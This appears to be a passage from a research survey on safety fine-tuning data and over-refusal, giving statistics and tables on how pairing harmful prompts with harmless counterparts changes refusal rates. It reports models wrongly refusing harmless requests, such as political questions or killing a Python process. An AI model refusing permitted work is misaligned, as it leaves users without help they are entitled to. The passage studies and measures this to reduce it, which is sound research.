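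The team added 4,986 of the harmless prompts to 32,405 political refusals. During training, a penalty kept the model's responses to the harmless prompts close to the original model's. On 1,539 held-out pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Retraining with a different random seed could change the wrongful refusal rate on these pairs by as much as 6.5 points, far less than the 28.78-point drop.

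The repair was local. In another comparison, the training data already included 5,000 harmless SafeChain examples, and the team added 5,000 political counterparts.

| Model | Harmless political prompts refused | XSTest's safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| Distilled 7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

After training on general harmless examples, the models still refused most harmless political questions. The team then added harmless political counterparts, but these did not reduce refusals of questions about killing a Python process. To address those refusals, the team made another set of 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, in 18 types such as double meanings, figures of speech and violent verbs aimed at objects. These prompts reduced refusals on XSTest. The paper gives conflicting accounts of their effect on unsafe responses,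 stating in one place that these fell and in another that they rose from near zero.

The source of the answers to harmless prompts also matters. When the target model's own verified responses replaced SafeChain's, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. STAR-1's 915 answers to harmless prompts come from DeepSeek-R1, so a developer could try the same replacement without changing the prompts. Developers can also change how the answers to harmful prompts are worded. Kim and Kim found that giving reasons instead of stock refusals still helped when they combined it with methods that adjust a model while it is running.

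### Why the number of harmful prompts is not enough

Dataset builders usually advertise how many harmful prompts they have, but that number doesn't predict where a model will stop refusing.

| Training data | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Kind of harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| STAR-1 with its harmless set | 1,000 | 915 | Innocent rewrites |
| TARS, reinforcement learning | 200 to 1,800 | 1,800 to 200 | Half ordinary, half look-alikes |
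| Xue and colleagues, matched | About 250 | 248 | Same scenario, harm removed |
| *Safety for Whom?*, with pairs | 32,405 | 4,986 | Same political subjects |

The datasets in the first two rows contain the same harmful prompts but produce noticeably different models. They are easy to confuse because Wang and colleagues released the 915 harmless records as a separate file. If a paper reports training on STAR-1 without specifying whether it used 1,000 records or 1,915, its over-refusal results are hard to interpret.

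The content of the harmless prompts, unlike their number, also reflects a policy about what the model should answer. One of the harmful examples in *Safety for Whom?* asks for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should be permanently disbanded. A public agency might want its chatbot to refuse this request, while a newspaper or a debating society would consider it an ordinary opinion piece. The newspaper could keep almost every harmful prompt in the set, move requests like this one to the harmless side, and pair them with good answers. The resulting model would respond very differently to the newspaper's writers.
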